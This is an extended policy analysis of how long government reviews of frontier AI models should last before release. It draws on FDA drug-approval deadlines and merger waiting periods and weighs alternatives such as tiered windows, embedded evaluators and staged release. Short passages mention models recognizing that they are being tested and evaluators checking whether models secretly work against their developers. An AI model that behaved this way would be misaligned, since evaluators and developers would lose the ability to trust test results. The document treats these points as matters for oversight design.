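Chinese developers also face checks before release, so a review in the United States would not be entirely one-sided. China's Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in effect since August 2023, require a security assessment and a filing with the regulator for services that could influence public opinion. The measures do not specify how many days the assessment may take. The 2022 rules on algorithms that they refer to give officials 30 working days to register a filing once the documents are complete, which is about six weeks and longer than the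 American limit of 30 days.

The two waits are not equivalent, because the Chinese rules cover services offered to the public in China and exempt companies that develop a model without offering it there. A Chinese developer could therefore publish a model's parameters for the rest of the world, or sell access abroad, before regulators approved its service at home. The filing delays sales to Chinese users more than it delays competition with American companies. Without figures for how long the assessments take in practice, it is impossible to say how much of an American delay they would offset.

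### Users and smaller companies

Users lose only the difference in value between the new model and the best one they can already buy. Nobody has measured this loss, but an example with invented numbers shows how large it could be. Suppose a programmer costs an employer $600 a day and the new model makes programmers 5% more productive than the old one does. The new model is then worth an extra $30 a day per programmer. A 30-day delay, with about 21 working days, would cost the employer $630 per programmer, or $630 million across a million programmers. That is more than the estimated loss to Anthropic, so a calculation that covers only developers could miss more than half of the cost.

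Most customers may lose much less than this. Two months after Fable 5 came out, it had about 11% of business spending, and more customers had chosen the cheaper Opus 5, according to Pan. They evidently did not think the best model was worth the extra money, so they would have lost little by waiting a month for it. The loss falls mostly on people with harder problems, such as scientists and security teams, for whom a month of access might be worth more than the average.

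Users and developers also have different interests in whether a delay applies to every company. A company that waits alone loses a lot because its customers can buy a similar model from a rival, but those customers lose little. If every company waits, none of them falls behind, but users lose more because they can't get the improvement anywhere.

The cost of taking part in a review is also unknown. No company has published what it spends on the staff, computing power and secure place to run the model that a review requires. The nearest figure is for a different safety measure. Liu reports that OpenAI estimated that monitoring its models during training and evaluation takes about 20% as much computing power as the work being monitored. That expense grows with the amount of work monitored, regardless of how long a review lasts. Much of the cost of a review is probably the same for small and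 large developers, so it is a heavier burden for small ones.

Waiting is also harder for a small developer. A start-up with one product, $60 million in the bank and costs of $5 million a month has a year before its money runs out, and a 30-day delay before its first sale uses up a twelfth of that year. Anthropic can keep selling Opus while it waits for a new model to be reviewed. The estimate that a delay costs a tenth of revenue depends on the developer having older models to sell, so it does not apply to a newcomer.

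Few start-ups would have to wait under the framework as reported, because it covers only closed models with state-of-the-art capabilities. The companies most at risk are the few about to produce their first such model, and they also suffer most from the secrecy Stan criticised. The argument that this secrecy favours large companies is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about incentives. Nobody has documented a smaller company postponing a launch or losing a contract because of the framework.

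Small developers of open-weight models might gain from a delay. The framework does not cover them, and investors told Reuters that cheap open models could be a bigger challenge to Anthropic than Astra was. If closed models arrive 30 days later, some customers will have another month to try an open one.

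## What review deadlines did in medicine and merger control

The American review of frontier models is too new and too secret to show how a fixed deadline affects the people who have to meet it. But US officials have reviewed large mergers under deadlines since 1978 and new drugs since 1992, long enough for researchers to study both systems.

### The drug clock

In the two decades before 1992, the FDA had no deadline for deciding on a new drug, and critics complained about slow approvals more than about rejections. Under the Prescription Drug User Fee Act of 1992, drug companies paid fees that the FDA used to hire more reviewers, and in return the FDA accepted deadlines. It had six months to review "priority" drugs, which had no satisfactory alternative or were a significant improvement on existing ones, and 12 months to review the rest, called "standard" drugs. Congress shortened the standard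 deadline to 10 months in 1997, according to Harvard Magazine's *Prescription for Error?* (2008), and opponents warned that the fees would make the FDA too dependent on the companies it regulated.

The FDA's deadline for reviewing a drug is a target and does not limit how long a company may wait. The agency promises to decide on 90% of drugs in time, but no law obliges it to, and if it misses the deadline, the company still cannot sell the drug. The pressure on the FDA is financial. It stood to lose tens of millions of dollars for staff if it missed its targets, according to *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion* (Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues, 2012). Once a drug is late, it can no longer count towards the year's target, so the FDA has less reason to hurry.

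The average review time fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 months in 2001, according to KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*. The 2001 average was still longer than either deadline, partly because the FDA can meet a deadline by sending an application back for more work.

### Approvals just before the deadline

In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, a political scientist at Harvard, published a study of the deadlines with Evan James Zucker and Jerry Avorn. They used the approval times of all new molecular entities (drugs with an active ingredient new to the market) that the FDA reviewed between 1950 and 2004. They found that drugs approved shortly before the deadline were more likely than others to have safety problems later. FDA officials disputed the result, and Carpenter revisited the question in the 2012 paper with three new co-authors and a longer run of data,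 covering 1,034 drugs approved up to 2008.

In the newer data, approvals bunch at the deadline. Among priority drugs still under review in their sixth month, the approval rate was about 17 times what it had been at that stage before the Act. In the fourth month it had only doubled. Carpenter and colleagues describe this as an eightfold rise from the fourth month to the sixth, but their estimates for the two periods are reciprocals, so the estimates seem to compare the same month in different periods. The rate was also 11 times higher in the seventh month, so many approvals came slightly late. For standard drugs, the bunching moved from the twelfth month to the tenth when Congress moved the deadline, which is hard to explain except by the deadline.

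Carpenter and his co-authors then compared drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline with those approved at other times. Their main sample was 337 drugs approved from 1993 to 2007. The ranges below follow from their published standard errors:

| Later problem | Estimate for drugs approved just before the deadline | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New "black-box" warning, the most serious kind on a label | Odds 3.3 times as high | 1.2 to 8.7 |
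| Withdrawal for safety reasons | Odds 6.9 times as high | 1.5 to 32 |
| Safety alerts | 1.7 times as many | 1.1 to 2.6 |
| Maker stops selling a dosage form | Odds 1.5 times as high | 0.8 to 2.9 |

Withdrawals are rare, so the ranges are wide and a handful of wrongly coded drugs could change the result. If 2% of drugs approved at other times were later withdrawn, the central estimate would mean that about 12% of drugs approved just before the deadline were withdrawn, with a range from 3% to 39%.

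Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, critics at the FDA, made that kind of objection in *Time Enough for Safety*. They wrote that the 2012 data contained several clear errors and that the analysis left out obvious confounding variables. After correcting the data and adding the variables, they found no robust or statistically significant link between time limits and later safety problems. Nardinelli had also been one of the critics of the 2008 study. Neither side was neutral, because the FDA had its record to defend and Carpenter had his finding.

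Another difficulty is that drugs approved at the last minute may be harder cases. Reviewers can approve an easy drug early, and the ones they are still arguing about in the final month may well be riskier even without a deadline. Carpenter and his co-authors matched drugs on several characteristics to reduce this problem, but they could use only characteristics recorded in the data.

Evidence from other deadlines makes the link between deadlines and drug safety more believable. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2021) found that approvals around the world surge in December, at the ends of months and before national holidays, even where no rule gives regulators a reason to hurry. Drugs approved in these surges had more adverse effects, including more deaths, especially the drugs that regulators had rushed most. An approaching holiday does not itself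 make a drug more dangerous, although regulators may still choose which drugs to finish before it. A Cato Institute brief of the same title, based on the same research, suggests spreading approvals more evenly over time or giving some drugs from busy periods a second review.

Deadlines probably do the most harm to work done at the end of a review. In a 2003 survey by the health department's inspector general, FDA staff worried about a "rush to finalize drug labels at the end of the process". Labels contain the warnings that doctors rely on. Drugs reviewed under deadlines were also less likely to go before an advisory committee of outside experts than drugs reviewed without deadlines. It is uncertain whether this was even less likely for drugs approved in the last two months before a deadline, because the difference was significant in only one of Carpenter's two statistical models.

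In the 30-day AI review schedule worked out earlier, evaluators retest the repaired safeguards and write the report at the end. If they behave like drug reviewers, they would rush both, even though the retest is the main reason to prefer 30 days to 14.

A longer window would not necessarily remove the rush. Drug approvals bunched at the six-, ten- and twelve-month deadlines, and the link between approval near a deadline and later warnings, withdrawals and alerts was about as strong for priority drugs as for standard ones. Evaluators with 90 days might well be rushing on day 85. The extra time would still help if they used the earlier weeks for tests they would otherwise skip.

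### The value of faster approval

Delay also harms patients, because some of them need the drug while the FDA is still reviewing it. In *Cost-benefit analysis of the FDA*, Philipson, Berndt and colleagues (2008) used data on drug sales, review times and withdrawals to estimate the effects of the 1992 Act and its renewal. They found that faster access was worth $7 billion to $11 billion to drug companies and $7 billion to $20 billion to consumers. It saved the equivalent of 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs later withdrawn for safety reasons caused the loss of at most about 56,000 years.

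On these figures, the Act gained at least two and a half years of life for each one lost. The estimate of 56,000 years lost is deliberately high, because it assumes that the Act caused every withdrawal and that no patient benefited from the withdrawn drugs. But it leaves out any harm from drugs that stayed on the market with a new warning. The margin is thinner in dollars. Philipson and Sun estimate that faster reviews gained $18 billion to $31 billion and that the loss of safety cost at most $5.6 billion to $16.6 billion. With the lowest gain and the highest loss, the Act barely comes out ahead.

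These estimates are hard to reconcile with some of the opposing figures. Carpenter and colleagues linked each safety withdrawal to 29,741 more reports of adverse events associated with a death. If every report were a death that took away two years of life, the years lost with one withdrawal would exceed Philipson's upper limit for all withdrawals combined. Carpenter and colleagues call their numbers only suggestive, because doctors and companies report suspicions without certainty that the drug was the cause.

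The two groups also asked different questions. Philipson's group estimated the effect of the whole Act, including the new reviewers, whereas Carpenter's compared approvals near the deadline with other approvals. The Act could have prevented many more deaths than it caused, even if last-minute decisions did avoidable harm. Carpenter and his co-authors accept that the deadlines may have done more good than harm.

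*Does $760m a year of industry funding affect the FDA's drug approval* (Wolfe, 2014) describes a study indicating that black-box warnings and safety withdrawals had increased since the change in the approval process. Regulators also became better at detecting side effects in those years, which could explain some of the increase. A simple comparison of safety before and after the Act therefore does not settle whether the Act affected safety.

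Peltzman's economic study *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) is often cited in arguments against slow regulators, although it was not mainly about review time. It examined a 1962 law that made companies prove to the FDA that a new drug worked. Peltzman found that the cost of complying sharply reduced the number of new drugs, and that patients lost far more from missing good drugs than they saved by avoiding useless ones. The net effect was like a 5 to 10% tax on drug purchases. Reason's *Spotlight* (1976), a sympathetic account in a libertarian magazine, puts the net loss at $300 million to $400 million a year and reports that the law halved the number of new drugs.

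Peltzman's argument applies to AI if a review becomes so expensive that developers stop building some models. A 14-day review that required a year of preparation might have that effect on a large company, but a 30-day wait with little paperwork would not. His result is therefore more useful for deciding what evidence officials should require than for deciding how many days they should take.

Faster approval is most valuable when people have no alternative. *Peltzman Revisited*, a later update, found that accelerated approval of vaccines in 2020 had "unprecedented net benefits". The public had no earlier vaccine to use. AI users waiting for a new model can normally keep using the old one, so most of them lose much less from a delay. A hospital that needs the new model to find a flaw in its own software would lose more, because the old model is not an adequate substitute.

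### Thirty days for a merger

US merger law sets a waiting period much closer to the 30 days in the executive order. Under the Hart-Scott-Rodino Act of 1976, companies planning a merger above a certain size have to notify the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) and the Antitrust Division of the Justice Department, then normally wait 30 days before completing the deal. The wait is 15 days for cash tender offers, in which a buyer offers cash directly to shareholders, and for sales in bankruptcy. The agencies can end the wait early if they see no problem.

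If the agency sees a competition problem, it can issue a "second request" for documents and data before the first waiting period ends. The companies cannot close the deal until they have substantially complied and a further 30 days have passed, or 10 for a cash tender offer. After that, they may go ahead unless the agency acts to stop them.

Congress required review before mergers were completed because reviewing them afterward had worked badly. According to the FTC's *Hart-Scott-Rodino Annual Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, companies used to complete doubtful mergers before officials could study them, and courts were often unwilling to break up a merged company even if the merger was illegal. This argument applies even more strongly to open-weight models.

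Few mergers need the extension. In the 2025 fiscal year, the agencies opened an initial investigation into 9.7% of the deals in which they could have made a second request, and issued one in 2.1%. Over ten years the share with a second request stayed between 1.6% and 3.0%. Early termination varied much more:

| Fiscal year | Deals that could get a second request | Second requests | Requests for early termination | Granted |
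|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 1,772 | 54 (3.0%) | 1,374 | 1,102 (80%) |
| 2020 | 1,580 | 48 (3.0%) | 1,133 | 861 (76%) |
| 2022 | 3,029 | 47 (1.6%) | 1,345 | 5 (under 1%) |
| 2024 | 1,973 | 59 (3.0%) | 858 | 3 (under 1%) |
| 2025 | 1,944 | 41 (2.1%) | 911 | 265 (29%) |

The agencies suspended early termination in February 2021 and restored it four years later, according to the American Action Forum's *HSR Report Showed Early Terminations Are (Almost) Back* (2026). The limit was 30 days throughout, but the agencies granted most requests to finish sooner in 2016 and almost none in 2022. "Up to 30 days" in the executive order leaves officials the same freedom, so a developer can't plan on a short review.

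Extended reviews take far longer than the 60 days in the two statutory periods. Akin Gump's *Transparency In Merger Enforcement* (2026), a law firm's study of publicly disclosed cases, found that these reviews averaged 9.1 months in the first half of 2026. The average had peaked at 13.1 months in the third quarter of 2025, and before 2015 it was regularly under eight. The firm seems to count from a deal's announcement, which adds the time companies spend preparing their filing. About seven of the nine months still fall outside the two periods, and much of that time is probably spent collecting documents and negotiating.

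The 2026 sample is small, with only 16 investigations in the study's breakdown of outcomes, seven of which ended in a settlement. The study credits the Trump administration with the faster reviews, and it comes from a firm which advises merging companies and has reason to welcome that policy. The general pattern is still informative, because the average duration rose by more than half and then fell by almost a third under the same statutory deadlines.

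Officials can also lengthen the wait before the review period starts. In February 2025 the agencies introduced a form that required much more information from merging companies, and Akin Gump reports that companies typically needed more time to prepare it. A federal court struck the form down a year later. An AI framework could delay releases in the same way, without changing the 30-day review, by requiring a long risk report before officials accept a model.

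### Staff and the clock

The drug Act set a review deadline in exchange for fees that paid for reviewers, so the deadline cannot explain all of the faster approvals. Carpenter, Chernew and Smith (2003) studied 843 drug applications from 1977 to 2000 and found that reviews were 3.3 months shorter for every 100 extra FDA staff. The amount of money for staff seemed to matter much more than whether it came from companies or taxpayers.

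At that rate, about 420 extra staff would explain the whole fall from 33 months to 19. But the rate can't hold indefinitely, because the FDA's drug centre grew by more than 1,300 people between 1981 and 2005, which would have cut 45 months from a review that took only 33 in 1991. The study shows that staffing had a large effect, but it doesn't directly compare that effect with the deadline's. The main reason reviewers sped up is probably that they had both more staff and a deadline.

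The number of deals in which merger officials could issue a second request more than doubled, from 1,580 in 2020 to 3,413 in 2021, but the number of second requests rose only from 48 to 66. The extra deals may have been less worrying, or the agencies may not have had the staff for more long investigations. If several developers submitted models in the same week, AI evaluators would likewise have to choose between examining all of them less thoroughly and examining only some of them closely.

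Drug regulators have missed deadlines too. Pink Sheet's *Missed Review Deadlines Are Reminder That On-Time Approvals Are A Goal* reported that late decisions had returned after more than a decade of very high on-time rates. The FDA can decide late if it runs out of time, but AI evaluators under the executive order can't, because a developer is free to proceed after 30 days. A staff shortage would therefore lead to shallower reviews, or to officials informally pressing a developer to wait.

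Charging AI developers for reviews would help pay for staff but might also give the developers influence over the process. Drug companies came to provide almost three-quarters of the FDA's money for drug oversight. *FDA Depends on Industry Funding*, by the watchdog group POGO, describes 70 closed meetings between September 2015 and January 2016 in which FDA officials and the industry negotiated the agency's goals. After the Fable shutdown, Anthropic promised to lend government evaluators staff and computing power. This raises a similar concern, although evaluators may have nowhere else to get some of that expertise.

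A regulator can sometimes save time before the formal review begins. Since 2012 the FDA has given a "breakthrough" designation to drugs whose early results suggest a large improvement. Chandra, Kao and colleagues found in *Regulatory Incentives for Innovation* (2022) that the programme shortened clinical development by 23%, apparently without making the drugs less safe. The nearest equivalent for AI is for evaluators and developers to work together early, as when OpenAI gave officials a month of previews before the limited release of GPT-5.6.

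However, the use of special tracks tends to grow. The average number of drugs approved through priority review has more than doubled since 1992, and over half of the products approved since 1980 used at least one special designation or faster route, according to *Analysis of US Food and Drug Administration new drug and biologic approvals*. Some of that growth may reflect better drugs. But a developer offered a choice between a 14-day and a 90-day track would have a strong incentive to argue that its model belonged on the shorter one.

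### How far frontier models resemble drugs and mergers

The drug deadlines are no guide to how many days an AI review needs. A company finishes its clinical trials before it applies, so the FDA spends its six or ten months mainly checking evidence that already exists. AI evaluators have a small fraction of that time, and they have to produce much of the evidence during the review, sometimes with tests they have only just built.

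AI models also become outdated much faster than drugs. A drug patent lasts 20 years from filing, and a drug can stay in use for decades. Anthropic replaced Fable 5 after 84 days. A ten-month review of that model would have ended in April 2027, when the model would have been several generations old. Losing 30 days of sales would take less than 1% of a ten-year sales period for a drug, but more than a third of an 84-day period for a model. This comparison matters most when a delay affects only one model or one company, since delaying every model does not shorten their time on the market.

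Philipson's calculation is even harder to apply to AI. Patients who take an unsafe drug suffer most of its harm, and the number of patients limits how bad it can get. An AI model used for an attack harms people who never chose to use it, and the worst case could be far larger than anything on record. Drug regulators can estimate harm from decades of withdrawals and reports, while AI regulators have only a few months of incidents, none of them catastrophic. The finding that faster drug review was worth the risk is therefore weak evidence that faster AI review would be.

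Merging companies are not racing to release a product, and a month's delay by the FTC does not normally let rivals take over the market before the deal closes. Congress set a shorter waiting period for cash tender offers, probably because a bidder can lose a takeover contest while it waits. Those mergers are the most like an AI launch. The harm from a merger also starts mainly when the deal closes, and the law requires the companies to stay separate until then. In 2025, three oil companies agreed to pay $5.6 million for letting the buyer's side run parts of the target business too early. An AI model, by contrast, may be dangerous while its developer is still using it internally, before any review of the release has begun.

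The 30-day merger clock is short on average only because nearly all mergers are easy. If a simple case takes the full 30 days and an extended one takes 9.1 months (about 277 days), the average wait depends heavily on how many cases are extended:

| Share of cases extended | Basis | Average wait |
|---|---|---|
| 2.1% | All mergers, 2025 | 35 days |
| 21.1% | Mergers over $10 billion, 2025 | 82 days |
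| 50% | Assumption | 154 days |

The largest mergers are probably the better comparison for frontier models. Nineteen deals in fiscal 2025 were worth more than $10 billion, and four of them got a second request. Under the August framework, officials review models that are state-of-the-art and pose national security risks, which already excludes most of the easy cases. Some covered models will still be small updates to ones that evaluators know well, and those might need very little review time.

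The executive order has a short first review period, like the merger system, but no equivalent of the second request. A merger official who finds a problem on day 29 can extend the review, but an AI evaluator working under the order cannot, which is why some proposals would give officials that power. The merger figures suggest that officials could use it rarely. They also suggest that an extension would probably last months unless the rule limits the whole process, including the time for collecting documents and negotiating.

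## Alternatives to one fixed number of days

Thirty days may be more than evaluators need for a small update and too few for a model far more capable than the last one. Some proposals would vary the length of the review or replace it with a test the model has to pass. Others would start the work much earlier, so less of it remains at the end.

### Longer windows for bigger jumps

The executive order already has two tiers. A covered frontier model waits up to 30 days, and any other model does not wait. A finer scale would set the length of the review by how far the model surpasses the last one that evaluators studied. Nobody seems to have published a full schedule of this kind for releases. Amodei's proposal comes closest, because it would apply only to significantly more powerful models. A company would wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using such a model to help build the next one.

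Suppose, using invented numbers, that a minor update needs 10 more days of launch work after its final checkpoint, and a model with a large jump in capability needs 21. The review starts at the final checkpoint and runs alongside the launch work. Officials could review both models for 30 days, or they could use tiers and review the update for 14 days and the more capable model for 45.

| | Fixed window | Tiered window |
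|---|---|---|
| Minor update: testing time | 30 days | 14 days |
| Minor update: added delay | 20 days | 4 days |
| Large jump: testing time | 30 days | 45 days |
| Large jump: added delay | 9 days | 24 days |
| Three updates and one large jump: total added delay | 69 days | 36 days |
| Three updates and one large jump: total time under review | 120 days | 87 days |

If a developer releases three updates for every large jump, tiers cut the total delay almost in half and still give the riskiest model 15 more days of testing. On the schedule worked out earlier, the 45 days for a large jump are enough for two rounds of repair, or for starting again after a short retraining. The 14 days for an update are enough to rerun the benchmarks and simulated networks and read the transcripts. But the large jump comes out 24 days late instead of 9, and the developer's lead probably depends on that release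 most.

The main objection is that officials have to know the size of the jump before they run the tests that measure it. Version numbers are a poor guide. GPT-6.2 Astra sounds like a minor update to GPT-6 Astra, yet its median run through AISI's hardest network took little more than a third as long. Developers would also have a reason to understate their progress. In the example, a company that passed off its large jump as an update would launch 24 days sooner.

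Officials could provisionally set the length of a review by the computing power used in training, then extend it if the model's early scores surprised them. They would also have to compare each update with the last model that got a full review. Otherwise, five updates that each raised a score by 8% could raise it by 47% in total without ever leading to a longer review.

### Short windows that officials can extend

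Merger officials can extend their review of a worrying deal by issuing a second request. A similar rule for AI might give every covered model a 14-day review and add 30 days if evaluators found something on a published list, such as a universal jailbreak or an attack on a system outside the test. A developer with 21 days of launch work to do during the review would face no delay if the review ended on time and a 23-day delay if officials extended it. A fixed 30-day review would always delay that developer by 9 days, so the two-stage review would cause a shorter average delay if officials extended fewer than 39% of reviews.

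This design works best for problems that are quick to find and slow to fix, such as many jailbreaks. It helps much less with hidden behaviour, because a flaw that evaluators miss in the first 14 days never triggers the extension. At the testing speed assumed earlier, they would miss about a quarter of flaws.

An extension also needs its own limit, since extended merger reviews now average 9.1 months. 44 days exceeds the order's 30-day maximum, so officials would need the developer's consent or a new law.

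### Passing a test instead of waiting

Amodei's June proposal would make release depend on the results of third-party tests instead of a fixed number of days. The tester could be a government agency or a private organisation that the government authorises and inspects. Officials could block a model only over the four risks the proposal names, and Amodei wants protection against political favouritism. A well-prepared developer might finish the review in a few days, and a dangerous model could not be released just because a deadline had passed.

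Amodei's November essay goes further and suggests a law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, evaluators embedded in companies, a limit on how fast AI can build its own successors, and a slower pace for frontier AI as a whole. Johnson reports that, to slow the pace, Amodei would rather pause training or deployment until safeguards catch up than limit the computing power spent on research, because a pause gives companies a reason to build safer technology. The federal Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence could decide when a pause is warranted. This is probably CAISI under a new name, since Trump has told agencies to write "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence" (The Straits Times, *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion*, 2026).

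The Fable shutdown is the closest example so far of making a model's release depend on a condition. It shows how much the choice of standard matters, because the standard officials first demanded would have kept the model off the market permanently.

No test is yet good enough to replace a fixed number of days, since benchmarks soon go out of date and models often show signs of recognizing that they are being tested. A model that ought to fail could also pass by luck. If it has a 10% chance of passing on any attempt, and the developer can make small changes and try up to five times, it has a 41% chance of passing at least once. Using a new test for each attempt would help, but AISI's hardest network took five months to build. Requiring a minimum number of days as well as a test would at least stop a developer from treating a quick pass as proof of safety.

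The Carnegie Endowment, a foreign policy think tank, puts less weight on a single decision before launch. Its report *Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) explains how to carry out laws such as California's SB 53, under which companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check their claims. SB 53 has no review window, so it adds no delay. The report argues that AI changes too quickly for governments to set good rules in advance, so they should collect evidence first. The weakness of this approach is that if a developer publishes its evidence on launch day, the government can't check it in time to stop the launch. The report calls SB 53 a first step and recommends that California strengthen its capacity for evaluation.

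### Starting during training

Evaluators who get checkpoints during training can do much of their work before testing would delay the launch. But those checkpoints may be weaker than the model that is released, so evaluators who start early also need to test the final version.

The earlier numbers show how well this could work. Suppose evaluators have a one-in-ten chance of finding each flaw per day, and 40% of the final model's flaws appear only late in training. They spend 30 days on an unfinished checkpoint and then 21 days on the final one while the developer prepares the launch:

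0.6 × (1 − exp(−5.1)) + 0.4 × (1 − exp(−2.1)) ≈ 0.95.

Testing that starts before the final checkpoint finds about 95% of the flaws without delaying release. A 30-day window that opens at the final checkpoint also finds 95%, but delays release by 9 days. Starting early takes 51 days of evaluators' time instead of 30, so the developer benefits only if more evaluators are available. The estimate also assumes that flaws found early survive into the final model in a recognisable form.

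OpenAI is trying something like this. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that the company signed agreements with four outside groups on 16 November. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, with access to checkpoints and monitoring records. Apollo Research will have six people at the company for four months to examine whether training rewarded models for secretly working against their developers, whether models have tried this during internal use, and whether anyone would notice. Four months is longer than any review window the US government has considered, but the work need not delay a launch because it isn't tied to one.

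A review could also begin before staff use the model. METR's *Frontier Risk Report* recommended that outsiders periodically assess the risks of internal use at every leading developer. Anthropic's staff had an early version of Mythos Preview for 42 days before the company published its system card, so a 30-day review that started with internal deployment would have finished 12 days before the announcement.

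A review delays research if staff have to wait for it to finish before using the model, and the forecast by Gould and Bostock suggests that each day of waiting loses roughly two days of progress. Regular assessments during internal use avoid that loss, but they can't prevent damage on the first day. Anthropic's 24-hour review before internal deployment was one compromise, and a company could invite outsiders to take part in a similar review.

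### Evaluators inside the company

Embedded evaluators go further than an early start, because their review is continuous. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defined them as outsiders with ongoing, "employee-like access" who verify safety commitments, report incidents and assess both a company's training process and its finished models. Amodei compared them to the supervisors that regulators place inside some banks.

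According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company announced in October that it had begun to give a METR team this access and was also working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture. By the end of November, Johnson described all three as having employee-like access. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices on company equipment, with access like that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

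Reviewers who already know a company's training process, staff and last three models should need less time to review the next one. The evidence for this is thin but encouraging. METR published its assessment of AI-accelerated research at Anthropic on 5 November, three weeks after the company announced the new access. Its earlier report on four companies appeared 64 days after the assessment ended. The comparison is rough because the two projects covered different things and METR may have started work before the announcement.

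Early access makes evaluators a target for thieves. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key to its account for public models in March and probed its systems in May. It believes they got no sensitive information, but it treated both incidents as near-misses and spent more on security. A breach would be far more serious if an evaluator kept unreleased checkpoints on its own computers. Evaluators can reduce this risk by working on the developer's equipment, but this lets the developer control their tools.

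The work also takes many people and a lot of money. Anthropic and Accenture each expect to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation capacity over five years, according to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026). Spread evenly, Anthropic's minimum is $200 million a year. By the estimate in the previous chapter on costs, it would lose about that much from 11 days of added delay. A large developer could find this good value, but a start-up could not afford it.

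### Who the evaluators depend on

*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that it is not, because METR has too few staff and no authority that Anthropic cannot take away. Some of METR's staff also have close social ties to employees of AI companies, as METR has acknowledged. Gyges's argument is strongest when it compares METR with bank supervisors, because a bank cannot dismiss its supervisors.

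Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings, but it can require redactions within agreed categories and decides what falls into them. METR may tell readers when redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's terms at OpenAI are similar, but Apollo also cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. Mowshowitz welcomed the agreements but thought they fell short of Sam Altman's promise in September to match Anthropic's employee-level access.

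Funding evaluators is another difficulty. Anthropic wrote that evaluators should not depend financially on the company they evaluate, yet it is paying its own evaluator, Accenture. According to *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026), the company has conceded that pooled or government funding would be better and has promised a proposal on government support by 15 December.

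In a Federation of American Scientists paper, Mingyan Liu objects that the NSA both writes the standard for covered frontier models and decides which models meet it. Liu would have the Defense Department appoint federally funded research centres, such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, to check the assessments, while government agencies kept the final decision. These centres take no money from developers and already have secure buildings and technical staff. But they would be less independent of the government, because their sponsor would be the Defense Department, which includes the NSA. The extra check might improve a review but would not shorten it.

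These objections are a reason to doubt that embedded evaluators can replace a review by someone with the power to stop a release. Embedding evaluators can still shorten such a review if the officials trust what the embedded team tells them.

### What OpenAI and Google prefer

OpenAI has said more about what it dislikes than about how long a review should last. In June it planned to press for mandatory evaluations, but later that month it objected to making government control of access permanent. Its November agreements focus on models during training and internal use. Together, these suggest that it would accept a good deal of outside testing as long as officials did not then delay each launch.

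Google's position is less clear. It took part in METR's assessment of internal use early in the year, and in September it signed a voluntary White House accord along with Meta, OpenAI, xAI and others. According to Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises*, the signatories agreed to internal controls, outside audits and board scrutiny, and the White House was considering whether to make the terms binding. Those terms concern who checks a model, so they give little indication of whether Google would prefer a review of 14 days or 30.

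Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up part of the accord's message to companies as "police yourselves". Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, had raised the same objection to Amodei's plan twelve days before the signing. Karpf agreed that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but did not think the head of the company winning the race should set the pace. This criticism applies less to Amodei's proposed law than to the voluntary steps, because the law would bind Anthropic too.

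### Widening access in stages

In a staged release, the developer gives the model to a few users first and keeps testing it while the group grows. Anthropic did this with Mythos Preview, and OpenAI with GPT-5.6 and Astra. The developer earns some revenue during this stage. If the first group would provide 40% of the model's sales, the developer loses as much revenue in 30 days with only that group as in 18 days of complete delay.

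Real use also reveals problems too rare for a closed test to catch reliably. Suppose a model does something harmful once in a million tasks. A test of 3,000 runs has a 0.3% chance of showing it. If the first users give the model 200,000 tasks a day, the harm has a 95% chance of occurring within 15 days. If someone is monitoring for it, the developer can stop the rollout before millions more people have access.

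But carefully chosen companies rarely try to build weapons or steal from banks, so their use reveals little about deliberate misuse. The developer still needs expert attackers to test the safeguards before general release. Selection is also unfair because the order gives no public criteria for trusted partners. Liu proposes that the National Institute of Standards and Technology, a federal agency, publish criteria based on what an organisation does. A hospital or a small software maker could then find out in advance whether it qualified.

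### Models that anyone can download

Staged release fails once a developer publishes a model's parameters, because the developer can no longer withdraw the model or monitor how people use it. Even sharing the file with only twenty companies creates twenty places from which it can leak. Users can also remove built-in safeguards by training the model further. The developer could first offer the model in stages on its own computers, and publish the parameters only after some weeks. That would provide useful evidence, but publication would still be sudden and permanent.

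The best argument for giving open-weight models a longer window is that developers can't withdraw them after release. In the single-developer calculation, a flaw that would cause $100 billion of harm justified about 32 days of testing. If the developer of a closed model could withdraw it in time to prevent nine-tenths of that harm, the best length would fall to about 9 days, but an open-weight version would still need 32. Evaluators should also spend some of that time trying to remove the safeguards, because attackers will try to do the same.

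The August framework instead exempts open-weight models. Its defenders can point out that a voluntary American window would mostly delay American developers. If one of them waited 32 days and a Chinese company published an equally capable model on day 20, the last 12 days would do almost nothing to keep the capability from attackers. A longer window for open models therefore makes most sense when a model is well ahead of anything people can already download and no rival is about to publish its equal.
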